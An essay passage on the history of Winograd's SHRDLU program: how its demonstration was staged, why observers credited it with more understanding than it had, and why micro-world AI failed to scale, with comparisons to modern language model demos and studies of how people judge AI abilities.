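Google's video *Hands-on with Gemini*, from December 2023, is the closest modern parallel to TWDEMO. A person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures, and the Gemini model appears to watch and comment aloud in real time. Google had given the model still images from the footage, along with typed prompts. A note under the video said the company had shortened the outputs and reduced the delay. When reporters asked about it, a senior Google researcher replied that all the prompts and outputs were real, much as Winograd would later say of the responses in his script.

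By Winograd's account, his script showed the sentences SHRDLU had received, but Google's video did not show the model's actual prompt. In the video, a person silently makes three hand gestures, and the model identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. According to a post that Google published for developers, the model had received pictures of the three gestures together, with a question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. Unlike cutting out a delay, which makes a system look faster, leaving out the hint makes the task look harder than the one the model was given. The post included the real prompts, so its readers could see the difference, but far more people saw the video.

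### When anyone can type a command

A defender of today's language models can make a strong case that they are tested more openly than SHRDLU was. SHRDLU's reputation rested on a dialogue that its author had chosen, and according to McDonald, MIT sent out only a couple of dozen copies. Anyone can type whatever they like into a modern chatbot, and millions of people do, so a company that faked its product's abilities would be found out within hours.

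This is right about fakery, and public access is a real advance on 1970. A stranger could reveal a recording such as TWDEMO with one question. Public access also exposes the weakness that Minsky and Papert warned about, since ordinary users change the subject all the time. A chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated purposes can't depend on a conversation scripted line by line.

Public use of chatbots is less help in finding out how often they work. At the Houston conference, the team counted every request, but nobody outside a company can do that for its chatbot. Outsiders see only the exchanges that users choose to post, which tend to be the most impressive and the most ridiculous. The examples are still selected, but now by users instead of builders.

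Users also adapt. *SHRDLU resurrection* advises people who try the translated program that rephrasing a sentence can often get past its bugs. For instance, the program accepts the order to stack three blocks if they leave out "will you please", although the display shows that it stacks only two. People who use any program daily learn which wordings work and stop noticing that they avoid the others. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the program is useful to them, but weaker evidence that it would understand a newcomer.

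A company can also change its product at any time. When a question that the system gets wrong becomes famous, the company may improve the system in general or correct only that answer, and a user who tries the question again sees the same success either way. Winograd's repairs between sessions left readers of his dialogue with the same uncertainty. Unlike those readers, a sceptical user of a public chatbot can try fifty similar questions, though someone still has to write them and count the failures.

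Robots get much less of this scrutiny because trying one requires a machine and space for it. Far fewer outsiders have given orders to a humanoid robot than to a chatbot, and most people still judge robots by the companies' own videos. Even someone who sees their robot at home bring the right glass needs to know whether an operator was helping.

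## Why did observers credit the program with more than it could do?

The specialists who wrote about SHRDLU in its first years were mostly careful. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, discussed it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973), alongside a program that played checkers and another that identified organic compounds. He thought Winograd's program could fairly be called a theory of language, or at least be said to contain one, but he added that such theories were "descriptive of specific domains, not of intelligence itself".

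Michie's boldest claim was that Winograd's work had "left no doubt" that machine translation could only be solved by systems with knowledge of the subject. SHRDLU showed only that knowledge of blocks helps a program interpret sentences about blocks, which leaves open whether some other method would work for translation. Today's translation systems learned from huge collections of text. Nobody had to write down facts about councilmen and demonstrations for them, though they may well have picked up some of those facts from the text.

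Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, called SHRDLU the "latest clear break-through" in their laboratory's work on English. They were measuring it against the modest aim of writing programs that understand complex English about a "simple mini-world". Several groups were connecting SHRDLU to other programs, but they said these uses did not go beyond its original capacity. They also considered having SHRDLU pass typed orders to the laboratory's vision system, and wrote that this might be "a good demonstration to the outside world" but was "really quite easy". They evidently knew that outsiders' reactions to a program were a poor guide to how difficult the work was.

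Minsky and Papert knew exactly what SHRDLU could do, but they badly underestimated how hard it would be to get from there to a machine that could do practical work. Their main goal was a computer with eyes and hands that could obey an order in ordinary English, such as one to find a faulty diode on a circuit board, probably the third in the row on the left, and replace it if necessary. The computer would have no diagram of the board. They were sure that this was within the state of the art and said they would be surprised if any of their milestones took as much as three years, but no such machine existed three years later. Their list of what the language program still needed included "new domain (electronics instead of blocks)" as a single item.

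### The press and the retellings

Newspapers were more excited, but about computers in general. In June 1973, *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story headlined "Latest Machines See, Hear, Speak and Sing—And May Outthink Man". That month it also quoted Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that the computer was "now showing intuition and the ability to think for itself".

The magazine article *Computers aren't so smart, after all* (1974) mocked stories of this kind. Its author complained that reporters were determined to believe and never noticed how artificial the programs' environments were. Yet he also wrote that computers were making "especially dramatic" progress in understanding language, and that there were "some showpiece programs which work slowly but well". He named none of them, but SHRDLU was the best-known such program. Even this sceptical author apparently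 took it on trust that the programs worked well, since a showpiece can reveal that a program is slow but can't establish that it works well.

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Bernard Williams argued over the same point in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in June 1974, after Williams had reviewed Dreyfus's book against AI. Dreyfus accused Williams of a "gullible belief in computer progress" for crediting recent work with "greatly increased sensitivity to context". Dreyfus took that phrase as an indirect reference to Winograd's program, SHRDLU, and objected that a world of blocks cuts language off from its human context. Williams replied that he had expressed no particular optimism about AI, only the view that it had learned from some old mistakes. He had indeed claimed little, but "sensitivity to context" describes a general ability, and SHRDLU had shown it only in the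 one context Winograd had built.

In 1970 the builders warned that the program knew only about blocks and that the dialogue showed it at its best. Later accounts were more likely to repeat the first warning than the second. The web page *Winograd's SHRDLU* quotes a later commendation that concedes that the program can converse only about a tabletop, but then says that SHRDLU "really understands this world" and that such systems "undoubtedly herald the future". A reader would learn that SHRDLU could not discuss other subjects, but not that it might fail on an ordinary sentence about blocks. The college page *SHRDLU the Robot* says that the program can discuss the "motives" of its own actions. Winograd (1973) had written, more cautiously, that a person could question it "to a limited extent about its reasoning".

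The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *Brainstorms* (1978) that much of the fanfare rested on the assumption that SHRDLU was a psychologically realistic speaker of English, and that Winograd was not to blame for this. He thought Winograd's real contribution was to explore what any system needs if it is to take directions, plan, change the world and keep track of the changes. He agreed that SHRDLU had no rich understanding of most of its words, but thought this was irrelevant.

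### "Because you asked me to"

If the builders were mostly open about the program's limits, the overstatement must have come partly from readers. Winograd warned that people read their own ideas of what ELIZA understood into its behaviour, and his warning also applies to SHRDLU.

It is natural to credit a program with understanding when it responds well. In a 1974 lecture, Winograd said that the obvious way to judge understanding is to look at the response. If he asks you to do something and you do it, he can say that you understood. He soon added that a good response may come from a "special purpose trick". ELIZA, for example, answers any sentence that contains the word "mother" by asking to hear more about the user's family. A user who types "The prince's mother is the queen" gets the same reply as one who says he hates his mother.

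Dennett called SHRDLU's most famous reply, "Because you asked me to", "canned" because the program only had to print a stored sentence. Readers credited the program with the understanding they would expect from a child who gave the same answer. We would expect the child to be able to say "Because I felt like it" or "Because your assistant told me to" on another day, and to know the difference between a request and an order. SHRDLU had neither ability. Its reply was true, but it was the only reason the program could ever give for carrying out an order.

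Dennett noted that Winograd could have made the program print "REASON: PRIOR COMMAND TO DO THAT", which would have conveyed the same information but been less charming. He suggested that programmers prefer the friendlier wording because it is just as easy to store, suits a project about natural language, and is fun, especially when it fools outsiders.

### The ELIZA effect

The tendency to see understanding in a computer's words is now called the *ELIZA effect*. In his 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as reading far more understanding than is warranted into symbols, especially words, that a computer has strung together. His simplest example is a person who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it prints "THANK YOU".

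In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He was also surprised that so many people believed ELIZA had shown a general way to make computers understand language. He had written it partly to show how little a program needs to keep a conversation going.

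SHRDLU's reply to "grasp the pyramid" shows how the effect works on a better program. It answered "I don't understand which pyramid you mean" only because it had found more than one pyramid. But a person says this when one detail of an order is unclear, so the wording implies that the speaker understands the rest, including what a pyramid is and why someone might want one picked up. The blog post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* cites this wording and "By 'it', I assume you mean" as human phrases that make it hard not to imagine an intelligence behind the replies.

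The ELIZA effect explains only part of SHRDLU's reputation. ELIZA had no model of what its words referred to, but SHRDLU had searched a scene and found a real ambiguity. Someone who concluded that it could tell one pyramid from three would have been right. The effect explains why people went on to assume it could do much more.

### Names that do the programmer's work

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that programmers were also misleading themselves. He knew the laboratory well, and its 1973 proposal lists him as working on a project called "Learning to Understand". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he criticized what he called *wishful mnemonics*. A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of a program is for. McDermott argued that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead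 many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding.

The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another of McDermott's examples. A program that stores the statement that happiness is a STATE-OF-MIND seems to know something about happiness. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but the statement that happiness is a G1073 "looks much more dubious".

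We can test SHRDLU by replacing the names in its code with meaningless symbols. If (GRASP B1) becomes (G0034 B1), the arm still takes hold of the block. Anyone watching the screen could work out what G0034 meant, so the name GRASP is justified in this small world. But if we replace "own" with G0035, all that remains of what the user said about his property is a rule about colours and pyramids, with nothing about buying, lending or stealing. Winograd had in effect already run this test when he changed "like" to "own".

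McDermott conceded that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls of their field. The problem did not end with the programs he had in mind. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) found the same habit in the names of tests. When a program beat the human score on a set of questions called a reading comprehension dataset, a headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

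### A few good answers

Dennett later described an inference that would mislead people even if a program's wording were perfectly plain. His chapter *Can Machines Think?* (1985) discusses Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by seeing whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. A conversation covers only a tiny part of what a person can do, so the test relies on what Dennett called the *quick-probe assumption*, that anything that can do well in one must also be able to do a great many other intelligent things.

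Dennett compared it to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These four things don't make a city great, but the test works because a place that has all of them almost certainly has thousands of other things too. It stops working if a small town finds out about the test, hires some musicians, basketball players and a cook, and rents a Rembrandt.

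SHRDLU's dialogue shows how the quick-probe assumption can mislead. The program correctly answered a question about what "the tallest pyramid's support supports", which most people have to read twice. A person who could work out that question would certainly know whether one pyramid can stand on another, but when SHRDLU was asked this, it replied, "I don't know". Nested phrases strain people's memory, but SHRDLU handled them easily because its procedures for noun phrases could call themselves. Its success with them was no evidence of what it knew about pyramids.

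Dennett found a similar gap when he tried CYRUS, a Yale program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State. Asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of the Israeli prime minister, the program gave a fluent, detailed reply about a state dinner. Dennett then asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, and it could not answer yes or no.

Dennett did not reject Turing's test. He thought the quick-probe assumption was sound if the questioner could ask about anything and tried hard to expose the machine, but that it failed once someone restricted the subject. SHRDLU's audience was even less able to judge the program, because Winograd had chosen both the subject and the questions.

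### Measuring what people infer

All of these explanations came from people thinking about examples. Researchers have since run experiments that test parts of them, using language models.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people use one answer to predict whether another will be right. They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 predictions across 79 kinds of task, from school subjects to logic puzzles. Participants were fairly good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting language models.

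The researchers then worked out which questions people would give each model, based on what they had inferred about it. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. People soon see a weak model get something wrong and stop relying on it. After seeing a strong model succeed, however, they also trust it with questions that look easier, even though it may fail on them. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones fail less often, but the result depends on *where* a model fails as well as how often. SHRDLU is an extreme case because readers of the dialogue saw almost no failures.

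*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, came close to testing Dennett's point about wording. In the study, 2,165 Americans used what appeared to be a language model. It called itself either "I" or "the system", and answered either in text alone or in text with a voice. Participants rated the information as more accurate when they also heard it spoken. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the answers seem less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. So people can find the same information more believable when it is presented in a more human way.

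Length seems to have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers rewrote the explanations to express doubt where the model had low confidence, so hedging helps if it matches the chance of error.

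*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports an experiment in which each participant chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to act as a young internet user who used slang, but only 36 percent of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA, by then nearly sixty years old, 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, which also had no role and was chosen 21 percent of the time.

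The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so a change of manner was enough to double its score. But the participants were judging whether they were talking to a human, not how capable the model was, and someone may correctly identify a chatbot because its answers show too much knowledge. The experiment is strong evidence that manner affects whom people take for human, but only indirect evidence about what they think a machine can do.

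### When the inference is reasonable

We could hardly deal with other people without generalising from a few cases. An employer hires someone after an hour's interview, and a passenger gets into a taxi after hearing the driver repeat an address. This works because human abilities tend to go together, as Vafa and his colleagues' participants evidently knew when they made predictions about other people. Observers go wrong when they assume, without checking, that the same abilities go together in a machine.

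*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* defends those who were optimistic about SHRDLU at the time. It argues that insiders were not fooled, since they knew how simple the program was, and that they concluded understanding must be simpler than people had thought. If the approach had succeeded, we would now call SHRDLU an early machine that understood language, so the optimists look foolish mainly because of the later failures. I think the paper is right that their hope was reasonable, but it is too generous about how confident they were.

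Anyone who read the builders' warnings could have known that the dialogue was no substitute for testing the program on other people's sentences, although nobody in 1972 could have known how the approach would turn out.

Observers also make the opposite mistake and credit machines with too little. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), complained that computers already did many things no person could do without thinking, yet most people suspected that there was "only an illusion of thoughtful behavior". The magazine writer of 1974 noticed that activities lose status once machines take them over. Planning freight routes had once seemed to require judgement and experience, but after computers had done it for ten years, he doubted that anyone in the business still thought it did.

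People can also be quick to give up on a machine that makes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants rely on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human, apparently because its mistakes mattered more to them than its better record.

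In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to MacHack, a program written at MIT in the 1960s. The magazine writer nearly lost his first game against it too. He then found that it played badly in quiet positions, and within five games it had become too easy to beat to be interesting. Someone who saw only one of his games would have misjudged the program, overrating it after the first or underrating it after the last. The writer added that even if MacHack had won most or all of its games, he would still have felt that he was wasting his time.

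## Why did the programs fail outside the blocks world?

SHRDLU's builders expected it to lead to something bigger. In June 1973, Minsky and Papert made the order about the faulty diode a milestone to test this expectation, and they set conditions to keep the task from being made easy. They ruled out a diagram or any other description of the circuit board, as well as special marks on the board for the camera, like the magnetic characters on cheques. The person giving the order could use any English that a real technician, even one who wasn't particularly clever, would accept as clear.

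The order itself was hard to interpret because the speaker was guessing. It began with "I think" and said that the bad diode was "probably" the third in the row. A technician would realise this and check the other diodes if the third was fine, but SHRDLU had no way to treat a description as a guess. The laboratory's vision system could handle only objects with flat, uniform faces, such as blocks and wedges, whereas electronic parts are often curved, shiny and striped. Minsky and Papert listed all this as work still to do. They believed that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo mission, and that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them.

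### What became of the plans

Researchers elsewhere could already reach SHRDLU over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet. Winograd and his group were turning it from a demonstration into a program that other laboratories could use, with a manual and tools for tracing errors. This "export version" was probably the rewrite that McDonald remembered as so robust. It made SHRDLU easier to study, but the program still dealt only with the blocks world.

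Several students were also rewriting parts of SHRDLU in CONNIVER, a newer language meant to replace Micro-Planner. CONNIVER allowed one part of a problem-solving process to refer to another, and the students hoped it would help SHRDLU reason about hypothetical situations and about what was plausible. McDermott was using it for TOPLE, a program about a world like SHRDLU's. TOPLE was supposed to work out, for example, that someone who "went over to the chandelier" had walked to the part of the floor beneath it. But TOPLE did not read English, so McDermott gave it statements in a formal notation and left the connection to SHRDLU's grammar for a later version.

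The groups that connected SHRDLU to other programs used it as a front end, to interpret typed English for a program that did something else, such as answering questions. At MIT, G. Brown was writing a comparable grammar for German as a possible basis for a translator, and had got as far as a few problems with noun cases and prepositions. Much of Winograd's design could be reused in these ways, but a front end only passes on requests, so the program behind it must still contain knowledge of the subject.

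Minsky and Papert said it would be "a most important milestone" when people could extend SHRDLU by describing the extension in English. An engineer could then have explained electronics to the program instead of programming it. Neither that version of SHRDLU nor the machine that replaced diodes appeared. In 1975 Gerald Sussman and Richard Stallman, at the same laboratory, wrote a program that analysed electronic circuits, but someone had to type in a description of the circuit, which the 1973 conditions had ruled out.

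### A squirt gun for a red block

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland used a made-up conversation to show what was wrong with the idea of teaching SHRDLU in English. The Universe of Discourse's blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) quotes the conversation. A user offers to trade SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block, and the program replies that it doesn't know the word "trade". The user explains that a trade is a free exchange of property. The program doesn't know "free", so the user says that a free act is one done willingly. It doesn't know "act" either, and when the user says that acts are what people do on purpose, it doesn't know "people".

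Winograd's user could define "steeple" because the program already had definitions for "stack", "contains", "green", "cube" and "pyramid", and could check each of them against the table. A definition of "trade" has to refer to things that are not on the table.

| Word | Some of what a program would need to know |
|---|---|
| Property | An owner may use a thing, lend it or give it away, and other people may not simply take it |
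| Exchange | Each side gives something up and expects to be better off |
| Free | Agreeing to an offer is different from giving in to a threat |
| Act | Dropping a block on purpose is different from letting it slip |
| People | They want things, and they don't all want the same things |
| Squirt gun | It is a toy that shoots water, and most children need only one |

SHRDLU could give a reason for each of its movements, but nothing in its world happened by accident, so it never had to distinguish deliberate acts from accidents.

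A programmer could have cheated by writing a procedure for "trade" that swapped the owners of two objects and printed "OK". But that program would trade every block on the table for one squirt gun. To turn down a bad offer, it would have to know what things are worth, and to whom. Haugeland wanted the program to answer as a child might, by saying that it already has a squirt gun but will give two blocks and a pyramid for the user's slimy old frog. He pointed out that this answer presupposes that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first. It also presupposes that the frog is the user's to give, and that one may answer an offer with a different offer.

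Haugeland concluded that "the world of trading cannot be 'micro'" because there is no natural limit to what might matter in a trade. For example, a squirt gun the user offers may leak or belong to the user's brother. Haugeland thought the blocks world bore very little resemblance to a playroom.

Winograd never said SHRDLU could trade, so its inability to do so is no criticism of the program. But Minsky and Papert hoped to extend SHRDLU by explaining new things to it in English, and the made-up conversation is a good reason to think that this could not have taken the program far beyond blocks on a table.

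### Too many combinations

The most influential explanation at the time came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view of AI, so Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). British universities and funders then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

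Lighthill examined SHRDLU closely because some researchers had told him it had revived their optimism. He called Winograd's thesis a pleasure to read and praised its "deep originality". But he argued that it offered little hope except for the study of how people use language. He wrote that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient to make slow conversation possible" about a table top. Any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

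The *combinatorial explosion* is the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program may have to consider as its knowledge grows. If a scene has *n* objects and a description mentions *k* of them, there are up to *n*ᵏ ways to match the description to the scene. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" mentions two objects, so with ten objects there are at most 100 pairs to check. In a warehouse with 10,000 objects there are up to 100 million pairs, and a description that mentions four objects has up to 10¹⁶ possible matches. Word meanings multiply in the same way, so a sentence of ten words with three meanings each has 59,049 combinations of meanings.

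John McCarthy, founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, answered Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He said that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. In the warehouse, for instance, a program that kept a list of red cubes, and found three on it, would only need to check what those three supported. McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all.

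McCarthy thought AI deserved some of the blame. He wrote that much of the field suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports the result without identifying the mechanism that made it possible. Winograd didn't do this, since most of his thesis explains how the program works. McCarthy also complained that from time to time someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the necessary knowledge. His example was PLANNER, the MIT language on which Winograd's Micro-Planner was based. He said that belief in PLANNER had led to published predictions of what computers would do by when, and that its inventors had been mistaken.

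I think McCarthy had the stronger argument. In Haugeland's example, SHRDLU stops at the word "trade", before there is anything to search, so even a computer a million times faster would not have helped. Combinatorial explosion is a real obstacle, but a program faces it only after someone has given it the necessary knowledge.

But Lighthill was right about other things. He observed that problem-solving programs worked "when and only when" their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the subject. He also reported a general view, which proved correct, that nobody in the twentieth century would build a system that could learn and still handle a large body of knowledge effectively.

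### Too little knowledge

Minsky and Papert's own explanation, that programs did not yet know enough, fits the squirt-gun conversation much better. Their colleagues were finding out how much knowledge a program might need. In McDermott's example, a program that has just learned that a pen can be an enclosure for animals must not interpret "The man shot the pig in the pen" in the same way as "The man shot the pig in the heart". The two sentences have the same grammar, so the program can only use knowledge of pigs, pens and shooting to work out that "in the pen" is where the pig was and "in the heart" is where the bullet went.

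Eugene Charniak, who had worked with Winograd on Micro-Planner, tried to write down the knowledge needed to understand very short stories. In one, Janet decides to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back". Readers know that "it" is the new top. Charniak suggested a rule: if a person might not like a present, watch for someone returning it to the shop, and if someone does, conclude that the person did not like it.

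Charniak then changed the story so that Penny says only, "Jack will make you take it back". The rule never applies, because nothing has yet suggested that Jack might not want a top, but readers still understand that he would not like the present. Charniak loosened the rule to cover any present that a person might get, but he could keep inventing stories that depended on the same knowledge and did not fit the rule. In 1973 he was still looking for the correct version of this rule, which covered only one fact about birthday presents.

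Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was an ambitious attempt to supply the missing knowledge. Winograd described the plan in a 1987 talk that the journal Informatica reprinted in *Mind <> Computer* (1995). Lenat's team would first encode the content of about 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, and a large staff of "knowledge enterers" would then add "the last 99 percent". Lenat maintained that AI researchers had for years understood enough to do this, but "no one has sat down and done it".

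Lenat did try to write down what a program must know, and worked on the project, Cyc, until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of statements and rules. Minsky and Papert had guessed that less than a million would be enough. Companies found uses for Cyc, but it never became a program that could talk sensibly about whatever a stranger brought up. This counts heavily against Minsky and Papert's remark that the list of what a program must know is "only large", though it doesn't prove that a hundred million statements would also have failed.

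### Is a micro-world a small piece of the real one?

Hubert Dreyfus thought that more knowledge of this kind would never be enough. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he recalled that after SHRDLU it seemed researchers only had to extend the micro-worlds, combine them and make them more realistic. He and his brother Stuart had explained in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) why they thought this was impossible.

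Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished a "universe", a set of related facts, from a "world", such as the world of business or of the theatre. A world consists of objects, purposes, skills and practices, and makes sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns. A new shop assistant has to learn the prices and how to work the till, but already knows what it is to want something or to feel cheated. On this view, the business world is an elaboration of the everyday world and could not be built separately. They considered micro-worlds "isolated meaningless domains" that would not produce everyday life even if many were joined together.

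Minsky and Papert had defended micro-worlds by comparing them with engineering. An engineer can leave out friction and add it back later because the simplified system and the real one obey the same laws. But the blocks world leaves out the reasons anyone would want a block, and it is hard to see what one could add to the coordinates and the facts about which block supports which to put those reasons back.

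The brothers also doubted that common sense consists of facts. A child who plays with water and sand for several years learns what they typically do and how to respond, but this skill may not rest on a theory that a programmer could write down. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of rule-based programs, had argued that we must still unconsciously follow the rule by which we learned to tie our shoelaces. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning, people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

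Winograd came to a similar conclusion. In the talk that Informatica reprinted, he imagined a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor wants to examine the patient, he is asking whether she has food in front of her. If she is in hospital for anorexia, he is asking whether she has eaten a reasonable amount in the past day. After an operation, he may be asking whether she has taken anything by mouth. The nurse usually answers the question the doctor meant without noticing that it could have meant something else.

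A medical program may have one rule that begins "if the patient is eating" and another that decides when a patient counts as eating. Unless everyone who writes such rules means the same thing by "eating", the results are unpredictable. The programmers can replace the word with narrower terms, such as "currently dining" and "taking solids", and add rules about which to use in which context. But the words they use to describe those contexts also depend on context. Winograd called this an infinite regress. He considered it one reason rule-based programs were brittle, and he thought better engineering would not cure it.

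These arguments explain the failures better than they prove that this kind of AI is impossible, which Dreyfus admitted nobody had shown. McCarthy's *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986) accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of the field as "approximately correct", but said that programming common sense had looked difficult to him when he proposed it in 1958. One would expect a long run of failures whether the task were impossible or just very hard.

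### The case for starting small

Robert Simmons, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, defended micro-worlds while admitting nearly everything their critics said. Simmons and Novak's *Semantically Analyzing an English Subset for the Clowns Microworld* (1975) describes CLOWNS, a program that drew pictures for sentences such as "A clown on his head sails a boat from the dock to the lighthouse". The program defined "sail" as moving, by default in a boat and on water, so it could draw the boat even if the sentence didn't mention one.

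CLOWNS had taken about six months of one person's work, and Simmons thought a student could build the simplest program of this kind in two weeks. He wrote that a model of language in one micro-world was still "several orders of magnitude short" of the general use of language, but he was "incurably optimistic". A tiny world can be described completely, so a researcher can study a small part of English in great depth, and the picture immediately shows whether the program has misread a sentence. Researchers accumulate knowledge even if their programs are never combined. Simmons called building a small system a "necessary pre-requisite" to building a more sophisticated one.

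His plans show how hard the next step was. He had not yet tried nouns such as "circus" or "party", which each involve a series of events. He hoped soon to illustrate a sentence about the coconut palm being one of the first plants to appear on a new volcanic island. He could easily program a picture of a palm tree, but he saw that "first" and "new" would be difficult because neither can be drawn.

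Simmons was right that people learned from micro-worlds, though the main lesson was not the one he hoped for. Haugeland scorned the blocks world, but he credited Winograd and his colleagues with "an important scientific discovery", namely that the world does not divide into independent fragments. They could hardly have discovered this without trying to divide it. Today's language models did not grow out of a collection of micro-worlds, however, so micro-worlds do not appear to have been a "necessary pre-requisite". The models' builders trained them on huge amounts of text about many subjects at once.

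### Which explanations still hold

The Universe of Discourse describes a conversation in which its author asked Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to pretend that it had a blocks world, and then made it Haugeland's offer. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a big red block if he wanted one. He then proposed that the squirt gun would count as Claude's and the block as his. Claude agreed, and joked that it might use the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids.

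This is a single conversation that the author chose to publish, so we can't judge from it how reliable Claude is. But it does show that the old obstacle is gone, since no word in the offer stopped the program and nobody had to define "free" or "people" for it.

Minsky and Papert were right that a program needs an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, but wrong to think that people would have to write it down as statements. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill described now looks like a problem with one method, searching through combinations of stored facts. A language model doesn't respond that way, so adding to its knowledge need not slow it down as he feared.

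Winograd's explanation has lasted best. He said that nobody could fully list the background on which meaning depends, and the programs that later coped with open conversation did so without such a list. He allowed for this possibility in 1987, when he wrote that some of the limits he had described "need not apply" to a system that developed through experience. He did not predict that this would happen, and he called the neural networks of the time an unproved hypothesis. He was probably not thinking of a system that learned mostly from text.

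The Dreyfus brothers were right that micro-worlds would not combine to form the real world. Their larger claim, that common sense is a kind of know-how tied to human feelings and bodies, is harder to judge. Claude handled the trade well despite never having held a squirt gun. The brothers could reply that Claude learned from the writing of people who had held one, and that talking about a squirt gun is not the same as filling one.

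Dreyfus and Dreyfus also pointed out that a neural network may learn a different definition from its examples than the one its trainer had in mind. If the network then does something unexpected, the trainer will say that it has failed to generalise, when it may have been following that other definition all along. Suppose a robot learns "pick up the red block" from a thousand scenes in which the red block is always the nearest one. It may have learned to pick up the nearest block, and none of those scenes would reveal the difference. SHRDLU could not have made this mistake, because Winograd had specified which blocks were red.

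## How much of the performance was supplied by people?

Winograd gave SHRDLU a great deal of information, including which blocks were red. Some of this help affects what we can conclude from the program's successes, while the rest was ordinary engineering.

### What SHRDLU did not have to work out

| What people supplied | Did Winograd disclose it? | Why a viewer would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete and correct description of the scene | Yes, the thesis assumes "some sort of robot 'eye'" | The screen shows a picture, and the program seems to be looking at it too |
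| Objects already separated and named | Yes, in the thesis | Replies say "the blue pyramid" and never print B5 |
| An arm that never slips | Yes, in the thesis | The arm on the screen moves at the speed of a real one |
| A closed vocabulary of about 200 words | Yes, in the thesis | The user steps outside it only to teach the program a new word |
| A cooperative typist | Partly: the thesis mentions "a person", and Winograd described his line-by-line preparation in 1991 | The typed lines could be anyone's |
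| Stored paraphrases of "on top of" | Yes, in a note on the dialogue | The program seems to be explaining its own confusion |
| A special check for loaded questions | Yes, in a note on the dialogue | The reply sounds like someone who has spotted a trick |
| A stored reply to "thank you" | Yes, in a note on the dialogue | Good manners seem to come with understanding |

A careful reader of the thesis could have found nearly all of this. Someone who watches TWDEMO sees the conversation without the notes.

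People saved SHRDLU the most work by supplying its description of the scene. Minsky and Papert listed five stages in earlier vision programs: recording the light across an image, sharpening the contours, finding edges, grouping the edges into objects and identifying the objects. Every stage could go wrong, and the working systems of 1970 coped only with very simple objects, lit so that there were few shadows or reflections. SHRDLU was given the objects already identified, with no mistakes. If each of the five stages independently went wrong for one object in ten, a program with a real camera would start interpreting English with correct descriptions of only about 59 objects in 100.

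The arm was simplified too. To grasp a block, the hand moved to the centre of its top and turned on what Winograd called a "magnet", which could hold anything the program was allowed to move. The simplified grasping procedure in the thesis then recorded, without checking, that the hand was holding the block. Objects could not rotate, and each one rested on whatever was directly below its centre of gravity, so the program could not recognise that a simple bridge was supported. Winograd pointed this out and said a real robot would need a much more general idea of support. He had designed the model mainly to provide plenty of material for dialogue.

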